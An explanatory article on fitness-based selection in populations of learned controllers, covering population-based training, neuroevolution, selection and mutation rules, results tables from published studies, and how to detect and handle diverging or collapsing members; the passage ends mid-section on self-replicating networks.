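# Fitness-based selection in populations of learned agents: copying the best, removing the failing, and the loss of diversity

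## Learned controllers, populations and selection

Fitness-based selection is a way to improve machine-learning systems. An engineer trains or tests a group of them side by side, scores each one, replaces the worst with copies of the best, and repeats the process. Animal breeders work in much the same way, and computer scientists have applied the idea to neural networks since the 1980s.

Selection usually acts on controllers, also called policies, which are learned functions that map what an agent observes to what it does. The agent may be a robot, a character in a game or a program that answers questions. Most controllers today are neural networks, which have many weights, numbers that each set how strongly one simple unit acts on another.

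In *Real-time Interactive Neuro-evolution* (1998), Agogino, Stanley and Miikkulainen built a video game in which thirty "peons" leave a base, look for gold mines and try to avoid an enemy that kills on contact. Each peon has its own network. The network's eight inputs are the distances to mines and to enemies in each of four directions, and its two outputs set how far the peon moves north or south and east or west on the next step. With different weights, the same peon would move differently from the same spot.

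### Training one controller

The usual way to find good weights is gradient descent. The programmer chooses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and the computer moves each weight a small step downhill:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training repeats this step thousands or millions of times. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a training setting that gradient descent does not learn, so a person or some outer search has to pick it. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, point out that the final network is typically very sensitive to such choices, and that the best value may change during training.

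In the simplest case the data sit still: a pile of photographs, each with the right label attached. Reinforcement learning has no such pile. The controller acts, the environment hands back a number called the reward, and training pushes the weights towards behaviour that collects more of it. The quantity to maximise is the expected return, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

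where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The E matters. It means an average over everything that chance can do, and nobody ever observes that average. An engineer sees the return of this episode and that one, and a good peon that walks into an enemy on its second step scores badly.

The controller also produces its own training data, so a peon that never goes north never finds out about the northern mine. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* that this makes learning unstable even on a single fixed task, because the observations and training targets both change whenever the policy changes.

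As a result, two runs of the same program can end far apart. The random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, determines the initial weights and the exploratory moves. With *GzDRL* (2026), a toolkit for training in the Gazebo robot simulator, five runs of a hovering task with the same seed produced networks with identical weights. Five runs with different seeds produced five different networks, whose final returns had a standard deviation of about 7% of the mean. Runs diverge gradually because a slightly different network takes a different action, encounters a different situation, and learns something different from it. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the learning curves start close together and spread as training goes on, even among runs with identical starting networks and exploration seeds, where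 the only remaining source of variation was the graphics processor.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same method and hyperparameters, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two average curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), so anyone shown only those curves would have taken them for two different algorithms. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that even runs with similar final returns can behave differently, and therefore fail differently.

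Different random seeds produce a varied population to select from with no extra effort, but they also make it hard to tell a good controller from a lucky one.

### Loss, reward and fitness

Selection needs a score to rank by, and that score is the fitness. It need not equal the loss or the reward. In the peon game, Agogino and colleagues computed it as

fitness = (100 × mines found − 1000) / age

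so that a peon has to pay off a fixed cost of being born, and does better the faster it pays.

A programmer could instead train the same peons by gradient descent, with a reward of 100 points per mine. The loss would be the gap between the points the network predicts it will collect and the points it collects, since learning to predict future reward is a standard part of reinforcement learning. The three peons below are invented, but the fitness formula is real.

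| Peon | Mines found | Age (steps) | Points predicted | Points collected (reward) | Loss | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the base | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Slow and careful | 30 | 4,000 | 2,600 | 3,000 | 400 | 0.5 |
| Fast and bold | 20 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 2,000 | 300 | 1.0 |

The peon that stays at home has a perfect loss because a life in which nothing happens is easy to predict. The careful peon collects the most reward, but the bold one has the highest fitness and would be copied. The example also shows why engineers rarely rank reinforcement learners by loss. Each learner gathers the data used to compute its loss, so a low loss may only mean that the learner encountered little that was hard to predict.

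When fitness is kept separate from the training objective, it only has to rank the learners and doesn't need a slope for gradient descent to follow, so it can be a count of mines or the quality score of a translation. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the aim as improving the metric one truly cares about while training on another, and they illustrate this with a toy problem. The true goal is to maximise 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), which peaks when both weights are zero. Two learners start with both weights at 0.9, and each can follow only a substitute objective that ignores one of the weights. Each learner drives one weight to zero and leaves the other at 0.9. It then scores the maximum of 1.2 on its substitute objective but only about 0.4 on the true one.

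Training scores can also be misleading on real tasks, where the problem can be hard to spot. The textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a training curve may rise while the true task metric gets worse. Milder disagreement is common. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) lists runs that differ only in seed, with evaluation success between about 0.26 and 0.67. One run scored 0.46 in training and 0.53 at evaluation, while another scored 0.39 in training and 0.67 at evaluation, so selecting between them by training score would have removed the better controller.

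### The selection loop

A population is a set of controllers compared during selection. Each controller, together with its weights and training settings, is called a member. Selection runs in a loop of five steps.

1. Train or vary. Members take gradient steps, or simply carry whatever weights they received at birth.
2. Score. Each member acts in the task, and the program computes its fitness.
3. Rank. The program orders the members by fitness.
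4. Remove. Culling means stopping or overwriting a member because it scores badly or because its training has failed.
5. Copy with changes. Cloning means copying a strong member's weights, and often its settings, into the empty place. Mutation is a random change to the copy.

The details vary widely between systems. In the peon game, when the enemy kills a peon, the program replaces it with a copy of a highly ranked peon or, one time in five, with a cross between two of them. One new peon in five then receives random noise on a fifth of its weights. The whole population may go through the loop in step, or members may go through it one at a time while the others continue. Every member descends from one of the founders through a chain of copies, called its lineage. Jaderberg and colleagues drew the full family trees for some of their training runs, with a branch wherever one member overwrote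 another.

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals vary, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they do. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so copying a file of weights will serve as well as genes. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, objects that the third principle is too strong. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, then height evolves, even if being tall brings no advantage in the next generation. This matters for learned controllers because a clone inherits its parent's weights exactly, but its score only loosely resembles its parent's, which was partly luck.

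The loop needs all three conditions and fails differently without each one. Without variation, copying one member over another changes nothing, because the two are identical. Without heredity, only culling remains, which Godfrey-Smith argues is just part of natural selection. The machine-learning counterpart is random search, in which an engineer trains many networks independently with different hyperparameters and keeps the best. This finds the strongest of the initial networks, but no later network builds on it. Without differential survival, copying continues, but the population changes in no particular direction. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran this case as a control in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, removing two of twenty agents at random each round and replacing them with altered copies of randomly chosen parents.

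### What a copy inherits

Populations of learned agents differ most in what a copy inherits from its parent. In population-based training (PBT), introduced by Jaderberg and colleagues, members train by gradient descent between copying steps, and a clone receives its parent's trained weights. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. It mostly does not occur in animals, but it is easy to implement on a computer. Clones then diverge on their own because each gathers its own experience.

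In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) used no gradients. Their program creates offspring by adding random noise to a parent's weights, θ′ = θ + σε, where ε is a random draw and σ sets the size of the noise. An offspring's weights stay fixed for life, so the population learns only between generations. Mutation is the only source of new differences, and if σ were zero, selection could only find the best founder.

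Populations of language-model agents can evolve without any change to the model's weights. In a simulation by Pilgrim and colleagues, all twenty agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a task. To make an offspring, the program asked the same model to rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". Programs wrapped around a fixed model can evolve in the same way. Offspring inherit plain text, which is convenient because a person can read it. But two agents with very different prompts still share every weight, and presumably many weaknesses.

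### From the 1990s to 2026

The first algorithms for neuroevolution, the evolution of neural networks, date from the 1980s. *Neuroevolution* (Stanley, 2017), a participant's history of the field, describes early systems in which a person designed the network layout and evolution set only the weights. During the 1990s researchers began to let the layout evolve too. A favourite test was pole balancing, in which a network moves a cart to keep a hinged pole upright. Some groups combined evolution with ordinary learning, and Jaderberg and colleagues list several such hybrids from the late 1990s among the forerunners of PBT.

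The networks were tiny, and many researchers assumed that simple evolution would fail on large ones until several results in 2017 changed that view. In March a team at OpenAI published *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, whose method tests many perturbed copies of a single network and moves that network towards the better ones. By July Stanley was writing of a comeback. PBT followed in November, and in December Such and colleagues evolved networks of more than four million weights that played Atari games about as well as the standard gradient methods of the day. They attributed the revival to computing power, which they said had also made other old algorithms suddenly start to work.

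By 2023, researchers were using evolutionary search to improve prompts for language models, selecting for a target they had chosen themselves. In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues instead used a simulated market for selection. Their agents earned money for answering arithmetic problems, and altered copies of the profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt.

### What selection uses up

Selection acts on differences between members and, in doing so, removes them. In Lewontin's example from evening primroses, pollen with one version of a gene beats pollen with the other by 2.7 to 1, so the losing version becomes ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. He concludes that unless something opposes the process, the winner takes over the whole population apart from the occasional mutant. Copying controllers can reduce diversity just as fast. In one of the markets that Pilgrim and colleagues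 simulated, an average of 1.3 of the twenty founding lineages survived after 25 rounds. Random removal also eliminated lineages, but left an average of 6.7.

Some of this loss is intended, since an engineer who wants one good controller has no use for the bad ones. In the toy problem of Jaderberg and colleagues, the search reaches the true optimum when the weaker learner copies the better one every four steps, with small changes. There is only one peak to find, so nothing is lost when the learners become alike. On Atari games, however, the same researchers found that populations of ten or fewer gave less reliable and sometimes poorer results. They attributed this to too little diversity for a method that always follows the current leader. It is difficult to tell in advance whether selection will remove only failures or also something the population will need later.

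## Population-based training, step by step

PBT starts many training runs in parallel, as random search does. Random search uses much of its computing on runs with poor settings. Partway through training, PBT replaces the network and settings of a run that has fallen behind with copies from a better run, changes the copied settings a little, and continues training. The whole search takes about as long as a single training run because no run starts again from scratch.

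### The loop

Jaderberg and colleagues describe each member by its weights θ, its hyperparameters h and its latest score p. Every member runs the same program:

```
repeat until training ends:
    θ ← step(θ, h)
    p ← eval(θ)
    if ready:
        θ', h' ← exploit(population)
        if θ' differs from θ:
            θ ← θ'
            h ← explore(h')
            p ← eval(θ)
    save θ, h and p where the other members can read them
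```

*Step* is one update by gradient descent, and *eval* computes the fitness. *Ready* is usually a timer that lets each member train long enough for its current settings to have an effect. *Exploit* compares the member with the rest of the population and decides whether to replace its network with another member's. *Explore* picks new settings. At the end, the program returns the member with the highest fitness.

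Because of the inner "if", a member gets new settings only when it has just received new weights. A member that is doing well therefore keeps its learning rate, while its copies train with different ones. Each copy starts from a network that was already good, and the original continues from the same weights under the old settings. Comparing the two gives a small test of the new settings, although chance also contributes to any difference between them.

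The five functions are slots, and Jaderberg and colleagues filled them differently for each kind of task.

| | Games | Translation | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eval | Mean reward over the last 10 episodes | BLEU, the overlap with human translations | Inception score, high when a classifier finds the images clear and varied |
| Ready | Every 1 to 10 million agent steps | Every 2,000 gradient steps | Every 5,000 training steps |
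| Exploit | t-test or truncation | t-test | Truncation or binary tournament |
| Explore | × 0.8 or 1.2, or resample | × 0.8 or 1.2 | × 0.5 or 2.0 |

In the games, eval needs no extra episodes because it reuses those the member has already played for training, but a score from ten episodes is noisy.

### What a copy contains

The 2017 version copies the weights and the hyperparameters. For the image generators, it copies both the network that produces pictures and the network trained to distinguish them from photographs. Later versions also copy the state of the optimiser, the part of the program that applies the gradient steps. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) includes this state in its definition of the copying step.

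The optimiser state matters because most optimisers keep a history, such as a running average of recent gradients, which the copied network would otherwise lose. But the saved state also holds the donor's learning rate. Ray's *A Guide to Population Based Training with Tune*, the manual of a widely used open-source library, therefore loads the optimiser state first and then overwrites the old learning rate with the new one. If a programmer forgets the second step, the program doesn't crash, but the copy keeps training with the donor's settings and the exploration has no effect.

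The manual also advises saving checkpoints, the files that hold a member's state, at the same interval as copying. Otherwise a member may copy weights older than those that produced the donor's score.

### Why there is no coordinator

Each member makes decisions only about itself. Jaderberg and colleagues say that a practitioner who already has a random search set up can run PBT by adding only a shared place for files that every member can read and write. Members save their scores and checkpoints there. When a member is ready, it reads the other scores, and if it decides to switch, it loads another member's checkpoint. The member that saved it doesn't need to be running. No member waits for another, so a slow machine doesn't hold up the others.

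This convenience makes the comparisons less fair, because members reach different points in training at different times. Ray's *Visualizing Population Based Training (PBT) Hyperparameter Optimization* notes that a member may rank among the leaders and continue only because others have yet to report better results. Waiting for all members to reach the same point removes the problem but slows the run. For cheap machines that the cloud provider can withdraw at any moment, Jaderberg and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, starting to copy once most of the population has reached that point.

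A central controller can still be useful. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) splits training into short trials and has a controller assign them across a cluster. Each trial starts from saved weights and trains for a small number of steps. The system does not depend on how a trial works internally, so it can be used with any model or training procedure.

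### Three rules for choosing whom to copy

Under *t-test selection*, a member picks another at random and compares the last ten episode rewards of each. It copies the other only if the other's mean is higher and Welch's t-test, a standard check that allows the two sets to have different spreads, finds the gap too large to put down to chance. The test divides the gap between the means by its uncertainty:

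t = (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁²/10 + s₂²/10)

where m is a mean and s a standard deviation. Suppose one member averages 100 points and the other 110. If both have a standard deviation of 20, t is about 1.1 and no copying happens at the usual 5% level. With a standard deviation of 10, t is about 2.2 and the first member takes the second one's network.

A *binary tournament* drops the test. The member picks another at random and copies it if its score is better, by however little.

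*Truncation selection* ranks the whole population. Each member in the bottom 20% copies a randomly chosen member of the top 20%, and the rest continue. In a population of 40, the worst eight each copy one of the best eight.

The rules differ a good deal in selection pressure. If all 40 members were ready at once, truncation would overwrite eight of them. A tournament would overwrite about 20, because the worst member always loses, the best never does, and one in the middle loses about half the time. The t-test uses the same random pairs but overwrites a member only when the difference in scores is statistically significant, so it overwrites fewer members than a tournament, and fewer still when scores are noisy.

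Jaderberg and colleagues compared truncation with tournaments on image generation. According to their appendix, the best generator scored 6.89 with truncation and 6.74 with tournaments, each with an uncertainty of about 0.05. On the score used for selection, truncation led by only 6.80 to 6.77. They saw the same tendency in early Atari experiments and recommended truncation, but said that the effect of different rules needed more work.

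*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical treatment of PBT, uses another selection rule, drawing each parent with probability proportional to exp(F), where F is the parent's fitness. A lead of one point then makes a member 2.7 times as likely to become a parent, whatever scale the scores use. With Atari scores in the thousands, the rule would nearly always pick the single leader, and with accuracies between 0 and 1, it would pick almost at random. Anyone using it therefore has to rescale the scores first.

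### Two ways to change the settings

The first way is to *perturb* each copied hyperparameter by multiplying it by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random for each one separately. The second is to *resample*, drawing a new value from the range the starting values came from.

Perturbing is a local search. Reducing a learning rate tenfold takes eleven multiplications by 0.8. With the factors 0.5 and 2.0 that Jaderberg and colleagues used for image generation, it takes four. Resampling can cross the whole range at once, but it discards what the population has learned about that setting. With the factors 0.8 and 1.2, one step up and one step down leave a setting at 0.96 of its old value, so over many copies a setting that made no difference to fitness would tend to drift downwards.

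### The toy problem in numbers

The two-learner problem from the previous section, with its true objective of 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), shows how the parts work together. The learners train on a substitute,

Q̂(θ | h) = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²)

in which the hyperparameters h₀ and h₁ decide how much each weight counts. Both learners start at θ = [0.9, 0.9], where the true score is 1.2 − 1.62 = −0.42. Each gradient step multiplies θ₀ by (1 − 2ηh₀) and θ₁ by (1 − 2ηh₁), with η the learning rate. With h = [1, 0] the second factor is 1, so θ₁ never moves and the true score stops at 0.39. With h = [0, 1] the same happens to θ₀.

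Ray publishes the log of a run that copies every four steps. The run uses a slightly altered objective, with a factor of ¾ on the first term, so the two learners no longer tie. After four steps, the [0, 1] learner led by 0.24 to 0.06. The other learner copied the leader's weights and settings, drew a new h₁, and multiplied h₀ by 1.2. Neither learner could now move θ₀, because the copied h₀ was zero and stayed zero when multiplied.

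Four steps later the original leader was ahead again, 0.44 to 0.27, and the other learner copied it a second time. This time the copier resampled both settings, to about 0.92 and 0.63, so it could shrink both weights. At step 12 it led 0.68 to 0.53, and the original leader copied it. The new leader stayed ahead for eleven rounds. By step 100 both learners scored 1.2, while two learners without copying ended at 0.59 and 0.39.

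The run would have stalled if the program could only perturb settings, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. Perturbing can also push a setting outside its range. In the log, multiplying 0.92 by 1.2 gives 1.10, although the user specified a range of 0 to 1. Ray's manual warns that this can happen.

In the original version of the problem, Jaderberg and colleagues tried copying and exploration separately and found that copying brought most of the gain. Copying alone may be enough if the learner copies only the weights and keeps its own h. One learner shrinks θ₀, the other copies its weights and shrinks θ₁, and their progress adds up. If the second learner also copied the donor's h, and nothing changed h afterward, both would get stuck at 0.39.

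### The 2017 results

For the games, Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with a random search that used the same numbers of members and training steps. The scores are those of the best member.

| Task | Members | Settings that PBT could change | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels | 40 | Learning rate, entropy cost, unroll length | 93% of human level | 106% |
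| Atari, 4 games | 80 | Learning rate, entropy cost, intrinsic reward cost | 147% | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | Learning rate | 36% | 39% |
| English to German | 32 | Learning rate, three dropout rates | BLEU 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation | 45 | Two learning rates | Inception score 6.45 | 6.89 |

DeepMind Lab is a set of three-dimensional mazes and similar tasks. The entropy cost sets how strongly training encourages varied actions, and the unroll length is the number of past time steps used in each update. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training.

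These systems are long out of date, and only the differences between the columns still matter. The differences are mostly consistent. On DeepMind Lab, PBT did better on twelve of the fifteen levels, tied on one and did slightly worse on two. The headline averages, 93% without PBT and 106% with it, are hard to reproduce. A plain mean of the published level scores gives 135% and 150%, because one maze level scores nearly 600%, so the headline figures presumably come from a different kind of average. The gain is similar either way.

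The Atari figure comes from only four games, which the researchers chose because Feudal Networks, the network design they were training, does especially well on them. On Ms. Pac-Man, the score rose from 6,506 to 9,001.

The translation result is modest. PBT scored about a third of a point higher than random search, which had itself gained about a point over the stock settings (21.23, according to the appendix). The experiment used a small model with a reduced batch size. For image generation, the researchers took more care than usual in measuring fitness. They selected by an Inception score from one classifier and reported the score from another, so that PBT could not raise the reported score simply by exploiting the classifier used for selection.

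Jaderberg and colleagues give two reasons for the gains. The first is that when one member stumbles on a rewarding part of a game, its copies spread the discovery through the population. The second is that settings can change during training. In one maze level that requires memory, the unroll length grew gradually. In translation, a dropout rate rose almost tenfold, returned to its starting value, and then slowly rose again, a schedule few people would think to try. The learning rate meanwhile roughly followed the hand-made schedule, which, according to Jaderberg, usually takes months to perfect.

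To test whether changing the settings during training mattered, the researchers also trained from the start with the settings PBT had reached at the end. This did worse than full PBT on DeepMind Lab, because the final settings were good only for the end of training.

### Copying only weights or only settings

A second experiment tested parts of PBT separately on four DeepMind Lab levels, with populations of 20. One version copied only the hyperparameters, so each member kept its own weights. Another copied only the weights and never changed the hyperparameters. The scores are percentages of human level.

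| Level | Random search | Settings only | Weights only | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory task (non-match) | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe, colour | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Maze, random goal | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |
| Mean | 57.5 | 43.4 | 55.3 | 68.4 |

Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that the combination works best, and the table supports this on three of the four levels. They also report some benefit from copying weights alone, but this did better than random search on two levels and worse on the other two, and the means are about equal.

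Copying only settings was worse than no copying at all, probably because good settings are specific to a network and its stage of training. A struggling network may need quite different settings from the leader. The table gives no measure of spread, and reinforcement learning results vary widely between seeds, so the ranking of the two partial versions is uncertain.

### How many members

The researchers varied the population size on the Atari games, training every population three times. The table gives the average score of the best member on two of the games.

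| Members | Amidar, random search | Amidar, PBT | Ms. Pac-Man, random search | Ms. Pac-Man, PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,742 | 1,511 | 5,635 | 5,509 |
| 20 | 1,645 | 2,454 | 5,280 | 5,714 |
| 40 | 1,947 | 2,752 | 6,177 | 8,124 |
| 80 | 2,055 | 3,018 | 6,506 | 9,001 |

With ten members, PBT did worse than its baseline on two of the four games and slightly better on the other two, Gravitar and Enduro. The loss on Amidar is smaller than the spread of the PBT runs (±400), so it may be due to chance, but the large advantage PBT had with 20 or more members had clearly disappeared. With truncation selection in a population of ten, the bottom two members copy from the top two, so an early leader's copies can fill the population in only a few rounds.

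The researchers found that populations of 20 to 40 members gave consistent gains, and that larger ones helped further but with diminishing returns. Random search also improves with population size, since the best of 80 tries usually beats the best of 10. But PBT improved more on Amidar, where going from 10 members to 80 added about 1,500 points to PBT and 300 to random search.

### Later systems

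Several well-known game-playing systems have since used PBT. Xu and colleagues list the agents that reached human level at Capture the Flag in the shooter Quake III and those that reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II, both in 2019. Outside games, Li and colleagues used their version of PBT to train WaveNet, a network that generates speech, and Xu and colleagues applied PBT to language models.

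Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) brought population-based training to robotics with *DexPBT*, which they built for a simulated arm with a four-fingered hand. The arm and hand together have 23 joints, and some tasks use two arms, each with its own hand. In the hardest task, the robot must pick up an object and move it to up to 50 target positions and orientations in a row without dropping it. *DexPBT* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning gave very uneven results, because many behaviours earn some reward early on but few lead to a good solution.

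The modified algorithm splits the ranking into a top 30%, a middle 40% and a bottom 30%. The top members continue undisturbed. Each bottom member copies the weights of a random top member and gets altered hyperparameters. The middle members keep their weights but also get altered hyperparameters, which never happens in the original algorithm. Up to 70% of the population therefore tries new hyperparameters each round. Each hyperparameter has a 0.2 probability of being multiplied or divided by a random number between 1.1 and 1.5. Multiplication and division are equally likely, so the hyperparameters don't drift.

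DexPBT also delays copying until after the first 200 million simulation steps. According to the paper, this prevents the population from filling up with copies of one lucky seed. Once copying is allowed, members check their rank every 20 million steps, and a member whose settings have just changed gets 50 million steps to adapt before the next decision. At the reported speed of 50,000 steps a second for one arm, copying can start after a little over an hour, checks come about every seven minutes, and the adaptation period lasts about 17 minutes. A whole run takes about 30 hours.

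The settings that PBT can change include the reward itself. The robot earns separate rewards for reaching towards the object, lifting it and moving it to the target, and the program adjusts the size of each one. Fitness therefore cannot be the reward, or a member could climb the ranking just by paying itself more. The natural alternative is to count successes in a row, but the members face different standards. Each starts with a tolerance of 7.5 cm, which tightens in stages towards 1 cm as it improves. The authors combine the two:

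fitness = (7.5 − ε) / (7.5 − 1) + 0.01 × successes, while the tolerance ε is above 1 cm

fitness = 1 + successes, once ε has reached 1 cm

A member with three successes at a 3 cm tolerance scores 0.72 and ranks above one with ten successes at 4 cm, which scores 0.64. Once a member reaches the full precision, its score depends only on its number of successes.

DexPBT has no coordinator either. Its members share a network folder. A member that started late, perhaps because its job sat in a queue, compares itself only with the checkpoints the others saved at the same amount of experience, so it isn't unfairly ranked against members that have trained longer. If a machine fails, its last checkpoint stays in the ranking.

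With eight members, PBT beat the best of eight independent runs on all five tasks. On single-arm reorientation, none of the eight independent runs reached the 1 cm tolerance. On the two-armed version, PBT came close to 40 successes out of 50. Larger populations did better on the single-arm task, where the best of 32 members exceeded 42 successes, though each member of the larger populations also trained for twice as long.

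Only the run with 32 members found a slower strategy, in which the robot sometimes puts the object back on the table, turns it and picks it up again. The comparison with independent runs used equal computing time, but all the runs were in simulation, and the authors warn that such aggressive movements could damage a real robot. *Benchmarking Population-Based Reinforcement Learning across Robotic Tasks with GPU-Accelerated Simulation* (2024) extends the approach to three different learning algorithms and four other simulated tasks, including walking over rough terrain.

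### Defaults in current libraries

Most users take the intervals and thresholds from a library. By default, Ray's *PopulationBasedTraining* copies from the top 25% to the bottom 25%, resamples each setting with a probability of 0.25 and otherwise multiplies it by 0.8 or 1.2. It considers copying every 60 seconds of training, with no initial delay, and members do not wait for one another. Sixty seconds may be ample for a small network on a simple task, but it is far too short for a robot hand, for which DexPBT allows over an hour before the first copy. Users can instead set Ray's interval in training iterations or simulation steps. Ray's documentation warns that frequent copying slows training because members must keep saving and loading their state.

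Syne Tune, another library for tuning hyperparameters, adapted Ray's code and kept the same interval and fractions. Its default population is four, so the bottom quarter is one member, which copies the best one. This gives the search less variety than even the populations of ten that lost their advantage on Atari.

NVIDIA's guide to its robot-training software, Isaac Sim's *Population Based Training*, follows DexPBT but sets the cutoffs by distance from the mean score. In the example configuration, leaders score more than 0.1 standard deviations above the mean and underperformers more than 0.1 below, with a small minimum gap for both. Underperformers copy a random leader, and everyone else continues unchanged.

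This kind of cut adapts to the spread of scores. When all members score nearly the same, no member copies another, whereas truncation would still overwrite its fixed fraction. But if the scores follow a bell curve, about 46% of the population falls below a cut set 0.1 standard deviations under the mean, more than twice the share that truncation at 20% replaces. The guide recommends raising the thresholds for more diversity and using at least six members. Its example offsets some of the selection pressure by acting only every 50 million steps.

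## Noisy scores and the removal of members whose training diverges

Population-based training uses only the ranking to decide which members to overwrite. A member may rank at the bottom because its training has broken down, because it learns slowly, or because its last ten episodes went badly, and truncation selection overwrites it in each case. Overwriting a broken network loses nothing, but overwriting a slow or unlucky one may remove the lineage that would have performed best, so it is worth finding out why a member scores badly before replacing it.

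### What divergence looks like

The simplest cause of divergence is a learning rate that is too high. In the two-weight toy problem, each gradient step multiplies θ₀ by (1 − 2ηh₀). With h₀ = 1 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.8 and the weight shrinks towards zero. With η = 1.5, the factor is −2, so the weight changes sign and doubles in size at every step. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Starting from 0.9, the weight passes that limit after 129 steps, and the loss, which squares the weight, passes it after 65. Once the computer records the weight as infinity, the next step subtracts infinity from infinity, which gives NaN ("not a number"), and NaN spreads through every calculation that uses it.

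A NaN score also breaks selection. Any comparison with NaN is false, so in a binary tournament, no peer's score counts as higher than NaN, and a member with that score never copies a peer. It can stay in the population until training ends. The program has to test for NaN explicitly before ranking members.

Gradients can explode even when the learning rate is reasonable. A deep network computes its gradient by multiplying one factor per layer, and fifty factors of 1.5 multiply to about 640 million. The usual guard is clipping, which shrinks any gradient g longer than a limit c to length c:

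g ← g × min(1, c/‖g‖)

Reinforcement learning has a further problem, because the value network learns partly from its own predictions. Suppose it has a single weight w, values one situation at w and the next at 2w, and the move between them earns no reward. The update is

w ← w + α(γ × 2w − w)

where α is the learning rate. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by about 1.1. If training keeps revisiting this one move, the estimate grows more than 11,000-fold in 100 updates, although the true value is zero. Vincent, Wahren and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Q-Network*, note that theory no longer guarantees convergence when a neural network learns values from data that a different policy gathered.

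This failure is easy to detect because returns have an upper limit. If no step can earn more than 1 point and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an estimate of 5,000 must be wrong. A finer check compares the estimates with the returns the agent collects. *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, a 2022 survey, describes a method that builds confidence intervals from observed returns and stops relying on the network's predictions when they look biased.

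A policy can also change too much in a single update even when every number stays finite. Because it gathers its own training data, a policy that becomes bad then learns from bad experience. Engineers limit the change by comparing the new policy's probabilities with the old one's. In their tuned language-model runs, Xu and colleagues clipped the ratio of new to old probabilities, scaled for response length, to between 0.9997 and 1.0004. On one benchmark, they also abandoned any training iteration in which the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, exceeded 20.

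### Collapse, slow starts and bad luck

A learner can collapse without numerical problems. Xu and colleagues trained eight language models separately with settings that looked plausible but were too aggressive. The models' accuracy on a set of puzzles rose at first, then fell far below its early level and never recovered.

A single low score can't distinguish collapse from a slow start. The score history and the numbers inside the network usually can.

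| Problem | Score over time | Numbers inside the network | Does more training help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Falls to the floor or becomes undefined | Infinite, undefined or growing without limit | No |
| Collapse | Rises, then falls and stays low | Usually finite | Rarely |
| Slow start | Flat, then rises | Finite and steady | Yes |
| Bad luck | Dips in one evaluation | Finite and steady | The member needs a new score, not more training |

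Early in training, a slow starter has the same flat curve as a learner that will never improve, and there is no history to tell them apart. Most mistaken removals happen in this period.

### Detect, confirm, then act

The program can act on undefined values at once, but a low score needs confirmation, either from a second evaluation or from several low scores in a row. Some failures produce no score at all. In the system that Xu and colleagues built, a member that crashes or delivers no new evaluation for two and a half hours must either copy a peer or change its settings.

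The engineer then has four options.

| Action | Effect on lineages | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the member and leave its place empty | Its lineage ends and no other grows | The population shrinks |
| Roll it back to its own earlier checkpoint | All lineages survive | The same failure happens again |
| Overwrite it with a peer | Its lineage ends and the peer's doubles | Members become alike |
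| Restart it from random weights | Its lineage ends and a new one begins | The newcomer ranks last and needs protection |

Suppose eight of forty members, each from a different lineage, fail in the same round. Rolling them back to their own earlier checkpoints keeps all forty lineages. Stopping them leaves 32 members from 32 lineages, and overwriting them with copies of surviving members leaves forty members from at most 32 lineages. If overwriting continues for many rounds, more of the original lineages disappear.

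Rollback therefore preserves the most diversity, but it needs more care. With the same weights, settings and random seed, the run may fail again in the same way, so the program should change something, usually by lowering the learning rate. It must also restore the optimiser's state, because a running average inflated by huge gradients can ruin the restored weights within a few steps. The newest checkpoint may already be damaged, so it helps to keep several.

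Waiting to remove poor members can do harm when members share data. Vincent and colleagues point out that when all members train from a common replay buffer, a store of past experience, poor members fill it with poor data and can harm the others for a long time.

### Deleting networks in a soup

A small case of culling comes from artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in computer simulations. In *Self-Replication in Neural Networks*, Gabor, Illium and colleagues (2019) studied networks that process their own weights. Such a network reads one weight at a time, along with its position, and outputs a replacement.

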